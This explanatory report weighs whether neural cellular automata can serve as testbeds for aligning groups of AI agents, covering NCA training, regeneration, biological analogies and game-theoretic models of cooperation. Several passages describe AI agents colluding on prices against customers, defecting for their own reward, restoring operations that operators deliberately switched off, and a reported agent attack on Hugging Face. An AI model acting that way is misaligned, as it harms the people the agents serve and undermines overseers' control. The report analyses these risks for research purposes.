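# Neural cellular automata as testbeds for aligning collectives of AI agents: what transfers and what does not

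## What is a neural cellular automaton, and what would it be a testbed for?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state in steps, all by the same rule. In the simplest kind, a cell is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and the states of the cells around it. John von Neumann and others began to study such systems in the 1940s. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway made popular in 1970. In it, a live cell with more than three live neighbours dies, and a few similar conditions cover the other cases. Despite these simple rules, the Game of Life can in principle perform any computation that an ordinary computer can.

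It is easy to run a rule but hard to find one that produces a given result, because there are so many rules to choose from. A single row of on-off cells, each with one neighbour on either side, allows 2^(2^3) = 256 rules. For a flat grid with 3×3 neighbourhoods, *A New Kind of Network?* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) puts the number at 2^512. In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Jim Crutchfield and Peter Hraber used a genetic algorithm to search for rules. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, they evolved automata in which every cell had to end up in the state that most cells started in, although each cell had access only to its near neighbours.

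A neural cellular automaton (NCA) replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network, which its designer trains. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson of Google built the first one with the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University. They described it in 2020 in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* as a model of morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes its shape.

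Some researchers now look to these grids for lessons about AI agents, meaning AI systems that act toward a goal in an environment, such as language models with tools. The grids interest them because hundreds of simple parts produce a coherent whole and repair it when it is damaged, without a central controller. Whether this ability carries over to AI agents depends on what produces it in the grids.

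### One step of the automaton

Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to grow a picture, such as a lizard emoji, from a single live cell. Each cell in their grid holds 16 real numbers. Three are the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The fourth, alpha, gives the pixel's opacity and marks whether the cell is alive. The other twelve are hidden channels, which serve as memory and carry signals between cells. Training determines what these channels represent. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that the method does not work without them.

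Each update begins with a step the designers call perception, which takes as input the 3×3 block of cells centered on the cell being updated. Three fixed filters are applied to each of the 16 channels. One copies the cell's own value, and two Sobel filters, a standard tool in image processing, estimate how steeply the channel's values rise across and down the block. That gives 16 × 3 = 48 numbers. Mordvintsev and colleagues fixed the filters instead of learning them in training because living cells often rely on chemical gradients.

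The 48 numbers go into a layer of 128 units, which sets negative values to zero, and from there into a second layer that returns 16 numbers. The two layers have 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, hence the usual description of the model as having about 8,000 parameters. Every cell uses the same ones. The 16 numbers that come out are a change to the cell's state, and the automaton adds them to what was there before:

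x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + m_i(t) · f_θ( x_i(t), neighbours of i at t )

Here x_i(t) is the state of cell i at step t, f is the network, and θ denotes its parameters. The last layer's weights start at zero, so the untrained automaton does nothing.

The factor m_i(t) is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so on average half the cells update at each step. Ordinary cellular automata update all cells at once, which requires a shared clock, and Mordvintsev and colleagues did not think a self-organising system should have one. The exact update rate seems to matter little. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained the model at rates from 0.1 to 1.0 and found training unstable only at 0.1.

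The last step is the living mask, which sets a cell's 16 numbers to zero if no cell in the 3×3 block centered on it has an alpha above 0.1. The pattern can therefore grow only outward from living cells, and empty regions cannot store anything.

Information travels at most one cell per step in this procedure, so a signal from the centre of a grid 72 cells wide needs at least 36 steps to reach the edge. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same basic design, with 32 channels per cell and 12,416 parameters.

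### How one number for the whole picture shapes a local rule

In training, the automaton runs from its starting state for a random number of steps, between 64 and 96 in Masumori and colleagues' version of the original procedure. The designers then compare the visible channels with the target image, pixel by pixel:

L(θ) = average over all cells of ‖ visible part of x_i(T) − y_i ‖²

where T is the last step and y_i the colour and opacity that the image has at cell i. L is the global loss, one number that scores the whole grid's output. The twelve hidden channels do not enter it, and neither do the states along the way.

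To reduce L, the training procedure calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It can do so because states are continuous and every operation in the update permits a gradient, so that the calculation can run backwards from the final picture through every step (backpropagation through time). Leaving the living mask aside, the gradient is

dL/dθ = Σ_t Σ_i m_i(t) · [ ∂L/∂x_i(t+1) ] · [ ∂f_θ/∂θ at cell i, step t ]

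The first bracket measures how much the final error depends on cell i's state just after step t, including effects through the cell's own later states and through other cells. The second measures how the parameters influenced the cell's update at that step. The sum runs over all cells and all steps, so the gradient includes the effect of an update near the lizard's head at step 10 on errors in the tail at step 80. *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025), which applies the method to handwritten-style digits, describes this as adjusting local rules to satisfy global constraints.

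This is end-to-end training, and it uses a lot of memory for the size of the model because the computer has to store every intermediate state. Spitznagel and Keuper measured about 2.8 gigabytes of training memory for an NCA with 19,376 parameters. A conventional image network with 2.8 million parameters needed about 0.2 gigabytes on the same task.

### Grow, persist, regenerate

The procedure so far only trains an automaton to reach a picture. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran such automata for longer than the training had covered, some patterns died out, some kept growing without limit, and a few happened to be nearly stable. The loss had never scored what happened after the last training step, so training had not constrained the rule's behavior beyond that point.

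Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, calls the three training regimes growing (the one just described), persistent and regenerating. They differ mainly in the states from which training runs start.

To make the pattern persist, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of 1,024 grid states, each initially a single seed cell. At each training step they drew a batch of 32, replaced the worst-scoring one with a fresh seed, ran the automaton, applied the loss and returned the resulting grids to the pool. Later in training, most runs started from a partly or fully grown lizard, so the rule had to maintain the pattern as well as grow it. The aim was to make the picture an attractor, a state that a dynamical system moves toward from many nearby states.

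Some of these automata could also heal. The designers let three of them grow for 100 steps, then cut away halves of the pattern or a square from the middle. The lizard recovered well, though its training had not required it to. The other two behaved differently from each other, and Mordvintsev and colleagues warn that automata trained this way can just as well grow uncontrollably, fail to react, or destroy themselves when damaged.

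The automata learned to repair patterns reliably when the patterns were damaged during training. In the regenerating regime, the designers drew eight states from the pool, replaced the worst with a seed, and erased a random circle from each of the three best. They did not change the loss function. The automata became much more robust, even to rectangular cuts, which they had never seen in training. This method has since become routine. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026) reports 48 models, all trained with damage to three of every eight samples.

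The original article shows this in animations. Spitznagel and Keuper measured it on a scale where 100% means a return to the quality before the damage, 0% means no improvement and a negative score means the pattern kept getting worse. An NCA trained without the pool scored −196%, and one trained with it scored 59%. Their code damages only samples from the pool, so removing the pool also removes the damage, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on damage. The size of the network's input matters as well. Their version with the original Sobel filters and 8,000 parameters reached 85%, and one with a wider neighbourhood and 71,000 parameters reached 98%.

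One NCA is an exception to the rule that repair requires training on damage. In *CAX* (2024), Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully trained it to turn a noisy image into a clean one over a fixed number of steps, with no pool and no cutting. It regrew a gecko's severed tail, while the growing type was unstable under the same injury. Starting from noise may itself be a kind of repair training, since the automaton has to correct errors all over the grid. But the demonstration is one picture with one cut, so it doesn't settle whether repair requires such training.

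An automaton can repair damage without restoring the original pattern. Stovold trained one NCA to grow sixteen geckos with different combinations of legs, using a code in the seed cell to select which one grew. He then grew four-legged geckos and removed legs. The wounds closed within 40 to 50 steps, but the result was often one of the other geckos the NCA had been trained to grow, instead of the four-legged one selected by the seed. The remaining body had guided the repair, and the code in the seed had left no lasting record.

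### Three features that do the work

Three features of this set-up matter for the rest of this report: the cells share one rule, they have no objectives of their own, and the whole system is trained end to end on a single global loss.

Because all cells share the same rule, they differ only in their states. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare the rule to a genome, which is the same in every cell of a body while the chemistry around each cell varies. Any cell can take over any part of the picture if its neighbours' states lead it to, and no cell can follow a policy of its own, because it has nowhere to store one. *Neural cellular automata* (Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez, 2025), an otherwise favourable review of the method, lists this sameness among its limits as a model of biology, where cells are far more varied.

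The absence of individual objectives takes slightly more care. The loss is an average of pixel errors, and someone might object that each cell does then have a goal, namely to get its own pixel right. But no parameter belongs to a particular cell, so training has no way to improve one cell's pixel at the expense of the rest except by changing the rule for all of them, and it keeps such a change only if the total error falls. An update that does nothing for a cell's own colour and helps a distant part of the tail is, to the training procedure, as good as any other. (In game theory this is a common-payoff game, in which all participants receive the same reward.)

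The designer specifies the outcome for the whole, in this case with a picture. End-to-end training on a global loss then determines how each local interaction should contribute to that outcome, which would otherwise be the hard part. The cells run without central control, but they were trained by a central procedure with access to every cell's state at every step.

A designer can remove these features one at a time. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, for instance, puts several NCAs into one world, where each keeps learning to grow.

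### Testbed and target

Collective alignment is the question of whether a group of interacting agents, as a whole, does what its designers or principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) intend. A group can fail at this even when each agent behaves well. For example, ten scheduling agents can each serve their own user faithfully and together book the same room ten times. Whether an automaton does what its designers intend is unusually clear, because the intended result is an image and the loss measures how far the output is from it.

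A testbed is a simplified system on which researchers experiment to learn about another system, the target. Here the testbed is the automaton and the target is a collective of AI agents. (The picture an NCA grows is always called the "target image", to distinguish it from this target.) External validity is the degree to which a result from the testbed also holds in the target.

Each result raises two separate questions. The first is whether the experiment supports the paper's claim about the automaton, and the second is whether that claim also holds for AI agents. Spitznagel and Keuper's comparison only partly answers the first, because it shows that their full training recipe produces repair but does not show how much of that is due to the damage. More runs with the pool but without the damage would settle this. Further runs on a grid would not settle the second question, because the answer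 depends on facts about agents.

Ken Stanley, an AI researcher at Lila Sciences, raised a doubt of this second kind about biology. He told Quanta Magazine that natural evolution does not work toward a specific goal, such as an ideal fish. An NCA is trained toward a specific goal, so its lessons may not carry over to nature even if the experiments are sound.

The gap between testbed and target can also be small. Scientific American describes an experiment with simulated cubes, each running its own neural network. Researchers assembled them into nearly 500 shapes, such as boats, chairs and guitars, and the cubes had to identify the kind of object they formed by exchanging information with their neighbours. If an engineer built physical versions of these cubes and gave them all the same network and the same task, the target would share all three features with the automaton. The engineer would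 still have to check for faulty sensors and loose contacts, but the cubes would have no conflicts of interest.

Software agents are less like the cells of a neural cellular automaton. Someone might infer from the regeneration result that a collective trained under damage will repair itself. Mordvintsev and colleagues came close to saying this when they conjectured that this kind of modelling might help in "designing reliable, self-organising agents". Suppose a firm runs fifty agents that process insurance claims together, and several fail. For the inference to hold, at least the following would have to be true.

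- The agents have practised as a group. Someone has trained them together on episodes in which members failed, with a score for the joint result, and the training could change how each agent responds to the others. If the firm bought its agents from three suppliers and connected them afterwards, nothing like this has happened.
- The failures resemble the damage in training. An erased cell holds sixteen zeros and sends its neighbours no false signals. An agent that fails may go on sending messages, and they may be wrong or even hostile. The automata coped with cuts of a new shape, which is a much smaller step than from silence to deception.
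- The survivors are able to fill the gap. Any cell can become part of a tail. An agent that lacks the password to the payments system cannot stand in for the one that had it.
- The survivors have reason to fill it. This needs no thought in the automaton, where there is nothing for a cell to gain. Agents that act for rival principals may do better if a competitor's agent stays down.
- The state to which the group returns is the one its principals want. Stovold's geckos healed into the wrong animal because several stable patterns were available and the damage had removed the evidence of which was right. A group of agents that resumes smooth operation on last month's instructions has made the same mistake.

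Sometimes the principals don't want the last condition to be met, because they switched those agents off on purpose and want the gap to stay. The update rule of a Growing NCA has no input that distinguishes an accident from a decision by the operator. In both cases the grid contains zeros, and the cells around them grow back over them.

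## Why do some researchers expect lessons from cells to hold for AI agents?

The regeneration result applies to the insurance firm's agents only if many conditions hold. Some researchers are more hopeful about this kind of inference because they think living cells, the cells of an automaton and AI agents all face the same problem. In each case, many parts with limited information about their surroundings have to produce an outcome for the whole.

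No published paper appears to propose or test an NCA as a testbed for aligning AI agents. The closest may be *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which concerns agreement among cells that communicate in different ways and cites research on intercultural work groups. The case for transfer has to be pieced together from related claims.

1. Cells in a body and AI agents in a group face the same abstract problem.
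2. An NCA captures that problem.
3. Solutions carry over between systems that face the same problem.
4. Results from NCAs therefore inform the alignment of AI agents.

Levin and his co-authors argue from biology that cells face a problem of this kind, and Softmax, an independent research lab, holds that AI agents face it too. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez claim in their review that NCAs capture the problem. It is mostly an assumption that solutions carry over, though Levin has helped make a speculative argument that they do.

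### How a cell's goals can grow and shrink

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, take the word "goal" from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A goal is a state that a system works to reach or restore, whether or not it knows that it does so. A thermostat therefore has a goal. They call the size of the largest goal a system can pursue, in space and time, its cognitive light cone. A bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it. A person can pursue a goal that outlasts their own life, such as stabilising food prices over the coming century.

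On this view, groups of cells have larger goals than their individual members. If a surgeon grafts a tail onto the flank of a salamander, the tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers. Those cells are uninjured, so local repair cannot explain the change. Pezzulo and Levin infer that the body as a whole holds a target shape and steers its parts toward it, and they think it does so largely through voltage patterns across tissues. Experimenters can exploit this mechanism by injecting cells of a frog embryo with instructions for making certain ion channels, which alter the voltage pattern and lead the tissue to build an eye in an unusual place. If only a few cells receive the injection, they recruit untreated neighbours to complete the eye. This appeals to people who want to direct many AI agents because the experimenter can specify the outcome without specifying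 what each cell should do.

In cancer, this coordination breaks down. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes a cancer cell as one that has disconnected from the electrical and chemical network of its tissue. Its light cone shrinks to that of a single-celled ancestor, and the rest of the body becomes an environment for it to exploit. The cell keeps its abilities but uses them to survive, migrate and multiply instead of helping to maintain an organ. So a group can fail even though none of its members has become less competent, and an engineer who tested AI agents one at a time might find nothing wrong.

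Other descriptions fit the facts of cancer as well. Moreddu and Levin themselves list mutation and clonal selection among its mechanisms: cells vary, and the lines that multiply fastest take over the tumour. Someone who starts from selection will ask what gives a defector its advantage, while someone who starts from shrunken goals will look for the broken connection. Both accounts can be true of a tumour, but they suggest different remedies for a group of agents. (Selection also bears on why healthy cells cooperate in the first place, since the cells of a body are close genetic copies.)

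We cannot use a standard NCA to decide between these accounts, because its cells cannot become cancerous in this sense. Even in the automata that grew without limit, no cell left the group to pursue an older goal of its own.

### From tissue to machines

To carry the argument beyond biology, Pezzulo and Levin draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which organisms act so as to bring their sensations into line with the states they predict or need. The theory needs a way to say where an organism ends and its environment begins, and for this it uses a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary made up of sensory states s and active states a. For a cell these are, roughly, what its receptors register and what it does to its surroundings. If μ stands for the internal states and η for the external ones, the boundary satisfies

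p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) · p(η | s, a)

Once we know the states of the boundary, knowing the state of the inside gives us no further information about the outside. The definition does not involve membranes or proteins, so it can apply to a machine as easily as to a bacterium.

Blankets can nest. Each cell has one, the organism has a larger one around all of its cells, and Pezzulo and Levin suggest that social groups could have them too. The cells still pursue their own goals inside the larger boundary, but signals from the higher level restrict what they do. Pezzulo and Levin offer this arrangement as a blueprint for artificial intelligence. They add that nesting is only one possible statistical description, and that levels can compete or pursue incompatible goals.

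This formalism describes cells and agents in the same terms, but it does not address whether a group serves anyone outside it. Suppose ten pricing agents learn to keep prices high together. One could draw a boundary around the ten, identify a state they jointly restore after every disturbance, and call the group a larger agent with a larger goal, even though its customers, and probably the regulator, would consider it a cartel.

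Pezzulo and Levin also speculate about why solutions might carry over. Different systems may face the same problems, and those problems may have few workable solutions, so systems with very different histories arrive at similar ones. For example, eyes evolved independently in several lineages, and AI models with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, appear to form similar internal representations. They concede that the similarity among AI models may have a trivial cause, such as shared training data. Even if the argument is right, it applies only where the problems are the same, and a group whose members have conflicting interests faces a problem that a group without such conflicts does not.

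Both papers are cautious about present-day machines. Pezzulo and Levin write that "for now, robot cancer is not an issue", because engineers build machines from parts that have very little autonomy. Moreddu and Levin also say that robots and computers cannot yet undergo anything like cancer, since their components have no significant agendas of their own, but they regard this as a limitation. They want to copy features of tumours in engineering. For example, a network could redistribute its tasks when a server fails, much as a cancer spreads from its first site.

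Both passages are about a single machine and its components. In a collective of language-model agents, the parts do pursue goals, so by the same reasoning they could defect. Pezzulo and Levin's general advice would then apply. They say a collective has to keep shaping the options and rewards of its parts so that each part also benefits the whole when it pursues its own goals. Economists would call this incentive design, and the advice describes the task more than how to do it.

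### What the review claims for NCAs

Hartl and colleagues describe a living body as a "multiscale competency architecture", in which molecules, cells, tissues and the whole organism each solve problems at their own scale. They say that neural cellular automata (NCAs) reproduce this architecture by design.

The review gives good examples of local decisions combining to complete a larger task. Hartl, Levin and a third colleague evolved controllers for simulated microscopic swimmers in which each body segment acts on local information. The controllers worked for bodies of different sizes, and the swimmers kept moving when large fractions of their actuators were missing or disabled. Other researchers trained NCAs on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, using two or three examples per puzzle. Hartl and colleagues report results competitive with GPT-4.5 at a fraction of the cost, though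 newer language models have since far outperformed GPT-4.5.

These examples support the claim that many simple parts can do difficult things together, but they offer much less support for the claim about nested goals, because a cell in a standard NCA has no goal that could conflict with the grid's. The review's closest case is an evolutionary simulation that Pio-Lopez and colleagues published in 2023, in which cells' metabolic goals scale up into an anatomical goal for the whole. Hierarchical NCAs, which stack several grids so that coarser ones influence finer ones, are another attempt, but Hartl and colleagues say it remains unclear how best to couple or separate the levels.

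Their own list of limits is long. Apart from the sameness of the cells, the following items matter most for AI agents.

- The learned rules are largely opaque. A researcher can record every number in every cell and still not know why the rule works, and without knowing why, it is hard to judge whether it would work elsewhere. Hartl and colleagues nevertheless see some use in NCAs as transparent toy models, because designers can choose how complex to make them.
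- Few researchers have explored how NCAs relate to reinforcement learning or active inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a common way to train agents, and active inference is the theory that Pezzulo and Levin use to connect cells with machines. Both bridges from the grid to AI agents are therefore largely unbuilt.
- Separately trained NCAs do not fit together. Two of them can produce the same picture with incompatible internal signals, whereas the cells of living things share a biochemistry. Language-model agents from different suppliers can at least exchange sentences, so here the agents may resemble living cells more than the automata do.
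- It is hard to train one NCA to hold several target patterns. A group of agents usually has more than one job.

Hartl and colleagues mention alignment only briefly, in their conclusion. They write that developing AI on biological principles "may be beneficial for the problem of alignment", because such systems would be adaptable, resilient and collaborative, and because people could study them with the methods of neuroscience and psychology. They report no experiment testing this. The prediction also concerns future systems built like NCAs, and elsewhere in the review they say that today's language models do not really use the multiscale architecture. If anything, this counts against applying lessons from cells to agents built on those models.

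Levin co-wrote the first NCA article, this review and both papers on cells and machine intelligence, so they do not independently confirm one another. His laboratory also receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that plans to work on biologically inspired AI.

### Organic alignment

Softmax explicitly compares cells with AI agents. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment" as a process in which individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the healthy development of the group. Muscle cells and liver cells do different things, but both serve the organism. The lab sees the same process in animal packs, families, companies and nations, and wants to bring it about among "all people, both human and digital".

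Softmax plans for agents to first learn to align with each other in small groups. A successful group then counts as a larger agent, and many such groups form the training ground for the next scale. This continues until the agents can enter into organic alignment with humans. Softmax contrasts organic alignment with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules are wrong, which it thinks becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable.

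The objection to hierarchy has some force, since an obedient agent will carry out a mistaken order. But living bodies are an awkward model for an alternative, because people invited to join a larger whole would want better terms than cells get. Pezzulo and Levin describe how higher levels of the body continually steer their parts toward goals the parts have no knowledge of, and Moreddu and Levin list routine death among the functions of a healthy cell.

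Softmax also uses "alignment" in a different sense, to mean a relation among the members of a group rather than between the group and its principals. A group can have one kind of alignment without the other, as with the ten pricing agents. To address this, Softmax proposes bringing humans into the group, so that the group's flourishing includes theirs. It plans to do this last, after the agents have formed larger and more capable wholes among themselves.

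NCAs play a small part in this programme. Softmax lists them on its *research that inspires us* page as "a very natural multicellular approach to learning", but its own experiments use multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. Unlike an NCA, these agents are not trained end to end. Each learns from rewards while the others are also learning, so its environment keeps changing.

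The lab's *alignment league benchmark* shows what it wants to measure. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents gather resources and run machinery on an asteroid while a hostile swarm attacks. They can communicate only by moving and by displaying emotes, and the team receives a collective score. Softmax draws teams at random from a population of players to see which ones make their teams do better. A simple version of that measure would be

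contribution of player i = average score of teams with i − average score of all teams

This is a sensible test of a teammate, and it is closer to AI agents than a grid is, because the players can come from different developers and must infer each other's intentions. But the collective score gives everyone on a team the same payoff, and the measure does not count effects on people outside the team. According to PyPI's *cogames* page, the package for the benchmark's games has been retired in favour of its successor, Coworld. In *Train, eval, test, repeat*, Softmax now invites people to enter coding agents in leagues where the agents compete as well as cooperate.

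### When alignment costs the group something

In a healthy body, what a cell does for the organism usually helps the organism survive. Serving humans may not help a population of AI agents survive, and in *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) builds a model in which it hurts them. He calls this a "mouse model" for long-term alignment. Like Softmax, he draws on biology, but he uses natural selection rather than the organism.

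In his game, AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and they must trade with each other to make beer. Each agent then decides what share s of its beer b to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion. The chance that farm i takes over a newly available farm is proportional to

(1 − s_i) · b_i

A farm that gives half its beer to humans therefore expands half as fast as a selfish farm with the same output. In simulations where a language model made the decisions under a short written constitution, simple altruism soon disappeared. Farms that shared and refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer before collapsing. The constitution that worked best had farms share and exclude others only when enough of the population did the same.

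Chassang assumes that agents can read each other's constitutions before they trade, and that resources turn directly into more copies of an agent. He grants that the copying assumption does not match the official reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, where he thinks ideas spread from agent to agent instead. His model identifies a condition that the cell analogy leaves out. A body gains when its cells cooperate, but in Chassang's game alignment reduces growth even in a population made up entirely of aligned agents. The model does not prove that populations of agents will drift away from human interests.

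### Goals that nobody put in

Levin has doubts about alignment that are hard to reconcile with the hopeful sentence in the review. In his blog post *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, he questions whether a system's goals are simply those its designers gave it. He argues that even simple systems show competencies and motivations that are not in the algorithm in any conventional sense. One of his examples is work on classical sorting algorithms. Pezzulo and Levin report that such algorithms, run as a collection of separate agents, can work around defects and show abilities that nobody wrote into the code.

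He thinks engineers help minds enter the physical world rather than make them, and that a system's real motivations may have little to do with what its algorithm forces it to do. This goes further than the familiar point that software has bugs and unintended effects, and he acknowledges that it is highly controversial. The sorting result is weak evidence for this view, because unexpected behaviour in a simple system also fits the ordinary explanation that simple rules have consequences their designers did not foresee.

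The ordinary explanation is enough to weaken the argument from NCAs. A low loss is evidence only about the behaviour it measures, as was the case with the first automata that ran past the end of training. Anyone who used an NCA to study alignment would have to check for behaviour that the loss doesn't measure, and the same is true for a group of agents that scores well on its assigned task.

Levin also doubts that anyone could align an AI to "human values" in general, because human societies disagree about what a good life or a well-run society looks like. Anyone who tries has to pick particular values and say openly which ones, knowing that many people will object. The designers of the growing automaton had an easier choice because no one stood to lose from their choice of the lizard as a target.

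## Why do the cells cooperate?

Every Growing NCA combines a shared rule, cells without objectives of their own, and end-to-end training on one global loss, so running one cannot show which of these features produces the cooperation. In a small game, researchers can change one feature at a time and see how each affects cooperation.

Four players each hold one unit of some resource. Each decides how much of it, x between 0 and 1, to put into a common pot, and player i then receives

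u_i = 1 − x_i + 0.4 · (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)

A player keeps whatever they don't contribute, and each unit in the pot pays 0.4 to all four players, including the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each receives 1.6. If no one contributes, each receives 1. A lone defector among three full contributors receives the most, 2.2, while the contributors receive 1.2 each. A lone contributor receives 0.4.

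### One payoff or several

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-payoff game as one where u_i(a) = u_j(a) for every combination of actions a and every pair of players i and j, meaning that all players always receive the same payoff. In a general-sum game, each player has its own payoff. The payoffs need not add up to a fixed total, so the players may be able to gain together, but their interests can also conflict.

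The four-player game is general-sum. It is also what *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) calls a social dilemma, in which each player has a short-term reason to act selfishly, but the group is worse off if everyone does. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, is the one where no one contributes. This is because a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they put in the pot, whatever the others do.

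Now suppose that someone pays every player the group's total instead:

W = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 = 4 + 0.6 · (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)

Replacing u_i with W removes the dilemma, since contributing then raises everyone's payoff, but it also turns the original game into a different one. Emmons and colleagues leave the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because it cannot become a common-payoff game without losing its essential structure. Making the replacement requires control over what the players receive or what they train on, which the designer of an NCA has.

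### The problem that the designer solves

Each cell acts many times and has information only about its surroundings, so the automaton resembles a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a richer model than a one-shot game. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a Dec-POMDP by the following elements, which have close counterparts in the grid.

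| Element | Dec-POMDP | Growing NCA |
|---|---|---|
| State | the full situation at one step | the 16 numbers of every cell |
| Observation | what one member can perceive of the state | the 3×3 block around a cell |
| Action | what one member does | the change to a cell's 16 numbers |
| Transition | the probabilities of the next state, given all actions | adding the changes for a random half of the cells, then applying the living mask |
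| Reward | one number that depends on the state and everyone's actions | minus the global loss, after the last step |

A local policy specifies a member's action after each history of observations. The task is to find a local policy for each member so that the policies together maximize expected reward over a fixed number of steps. An NCA's rule has no record of the history except what the hidden channels carry forward.

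Emmons and colleagues describe Dec-POMDPs as problems in which the members independently follow policies that someone designed centrally for a common objective. This fits the growing automaton well, except that a Dec-POMDP allows a different policy for each member, while the NCA's designer gives every cell the same one. The designer also knows the transition function exactly and can differentiate it, which someone training a group of software agents usually can't do.

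### Whose reward the gradient follows

The training gradient of an NCA, as a sum over all cells and all steps, measures every update by its effect on the one loss L. Independent learners work differently. Each member i has its own parameters θ_i and its own reward R_i, and adjusts its actions a_i by

change in θ_i ∝ Σ_t [ ∂R_i/∂a_i(t) ] · [ ∂a_i(t)/∂θ_i ]

with the other members' parameters held fixed. If one of its actions ruins everyone else's reward, this expression stays the same.

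In the four-player game, the parameter is simply the contribution. A player's own payoff changes with it at a rate of −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so an independent learner contributes less and less until it reaches zero. The total payoff changes at a rate of −1 + 4 × 0.4 = +0.6, so a learner that follows the total ends at full contribution. (That the two slopes have the same size is an accident of the numbers.)

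Independent learning differs from the training of an NCA in two ways at once. An independent learner follows its own reward, and it also considers only the effect of its own action. One might blame the second of these for the defection, but a theorem about a different kind of network shows that this would be wrong. Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Coagent Networks*, study networks in which each unit is a small reinforcement learner that chooses its output at random, with probabilities that it adjusts over time. No gradient passes from one unit to another. Unit i follows the average of

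Σ_t e_i(t) · γ^t · G(t) · ∂ ln π_i / ∂θ_i

where π_i is the probability of the output it chose and e_i(t) is 1 if the unit acts at step t and 0 if it does not, much like the random update factor in an NCA. G(t) is the reward that the whole network collects from step t on, and γ discounts later rewards. Kostas and colleagues prove that these local gradients, put together, are the gradient of the network's total reward. If units share parameters, one adds up the local gradients for each shared parameter.

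Each unit in a coagent network adjusts only its own choices. *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (2019) points out that each unit also faces a changing environment, because the other units are learning too. The group still moves in the right direction on average because every unit has the same return, G. A shared reward is therefore enough for the units to cooperate, even though each adjusts only its own actions. Backpropagation through the whole grid is a way to calculate the shared gradient precisely, but cooperation does not depend on it.

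### Changing one feature at a time

First, we can remove the shared rule by giving each of the four players a separate parameter and training them all on the total W. Each slope is still +0.6, and all four players end up contributing everything. A designer could likewise give every cell of an NCA its own network and train them all on the one loss. Training would still push each cell toward the same picture, although a cell trained only in the tail would probably be a poor replacement for one in the head.

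Now keep the shared rule and take away the common objective. All four players use one parameter, x_i = θ, but each earns only its own u_i. The result depends on how the training procedure calculates the slope. If it treats the other three contributions as fixed while it works out the effect of player i's action, it gets −0.6. It gets the same number for every player, so θ falls to zero, and four identical players all defect. If the procedure takes into account that a change in θ changes everyone's behaviour, then player i's payoff is

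u_i = 1 − θ + 0.4 × 4θ = 1 + 0.6θ

with a slope of +0.6, and all four contribute.

| Rule | What each update follows | Slope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | total payoff | +0.6 | all contribute |
| Shared | total payoff | +0.6 per player | all contribute |
| Separate | own payoff, others fixed | −0.6 | none contributes |
| Shared | own payoff, others fixed | −0.6 | none contributes |
| Shared | own payoff, others change too | +0.6 | all contribute |

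A growing NCA corresponds to the second row. As the fourth row shows, parameter sharing alone does not remove the conflict. Parameter sharing makes cooperation possible without a common reward, but only if the training procedure accounts for all the players changing together.

Training a language model against copies of itself usually puts it in the fourth row. Piche and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against each other in a game they call Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines whether a coin is worth 10 or 1 to a player, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. They earn the most together if they tell the truth and the one with the higher value takes all the coins. When the researchers rewarded each copy for its own coins, the copies told each other their hands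 honestly and then both claimed all the coins. The game splits the coins evenly in that case, which gives an average of 27.5 per player per round. When each copy's reward was the sum of both players' rewards, the average rose to 49.9 out of a maximum of 50.

Switching to summed rewards is the same step as moving from the fourth row of the table to the fifth. If a training procedure credits a shared rule with the effect of every copy's actions on every copy's reward, the terms add up to the gradient of the total reward. The experiment therefore matches the arithmetic closely, though it covers only two players. The researchers trained models from several families on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. All of them started out more cooperative than greedy play would be and lost that extra cooperation during training.

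Identical learners with individual rewards can avoid mutual defection. When players meet repeatedly, a player's action can change what the others do later, so cooperation may benefit even a selfish player. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that Q-learners, which estimate the long-run value of each action, can learn collusive policies when they play a repeated dilemma against themselves. Piche and colleagues also used repeated rounds, but their learners still behaved greedily, so the outcome seems to depend on the learning method as well as the game.

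### Cooperators among strangers

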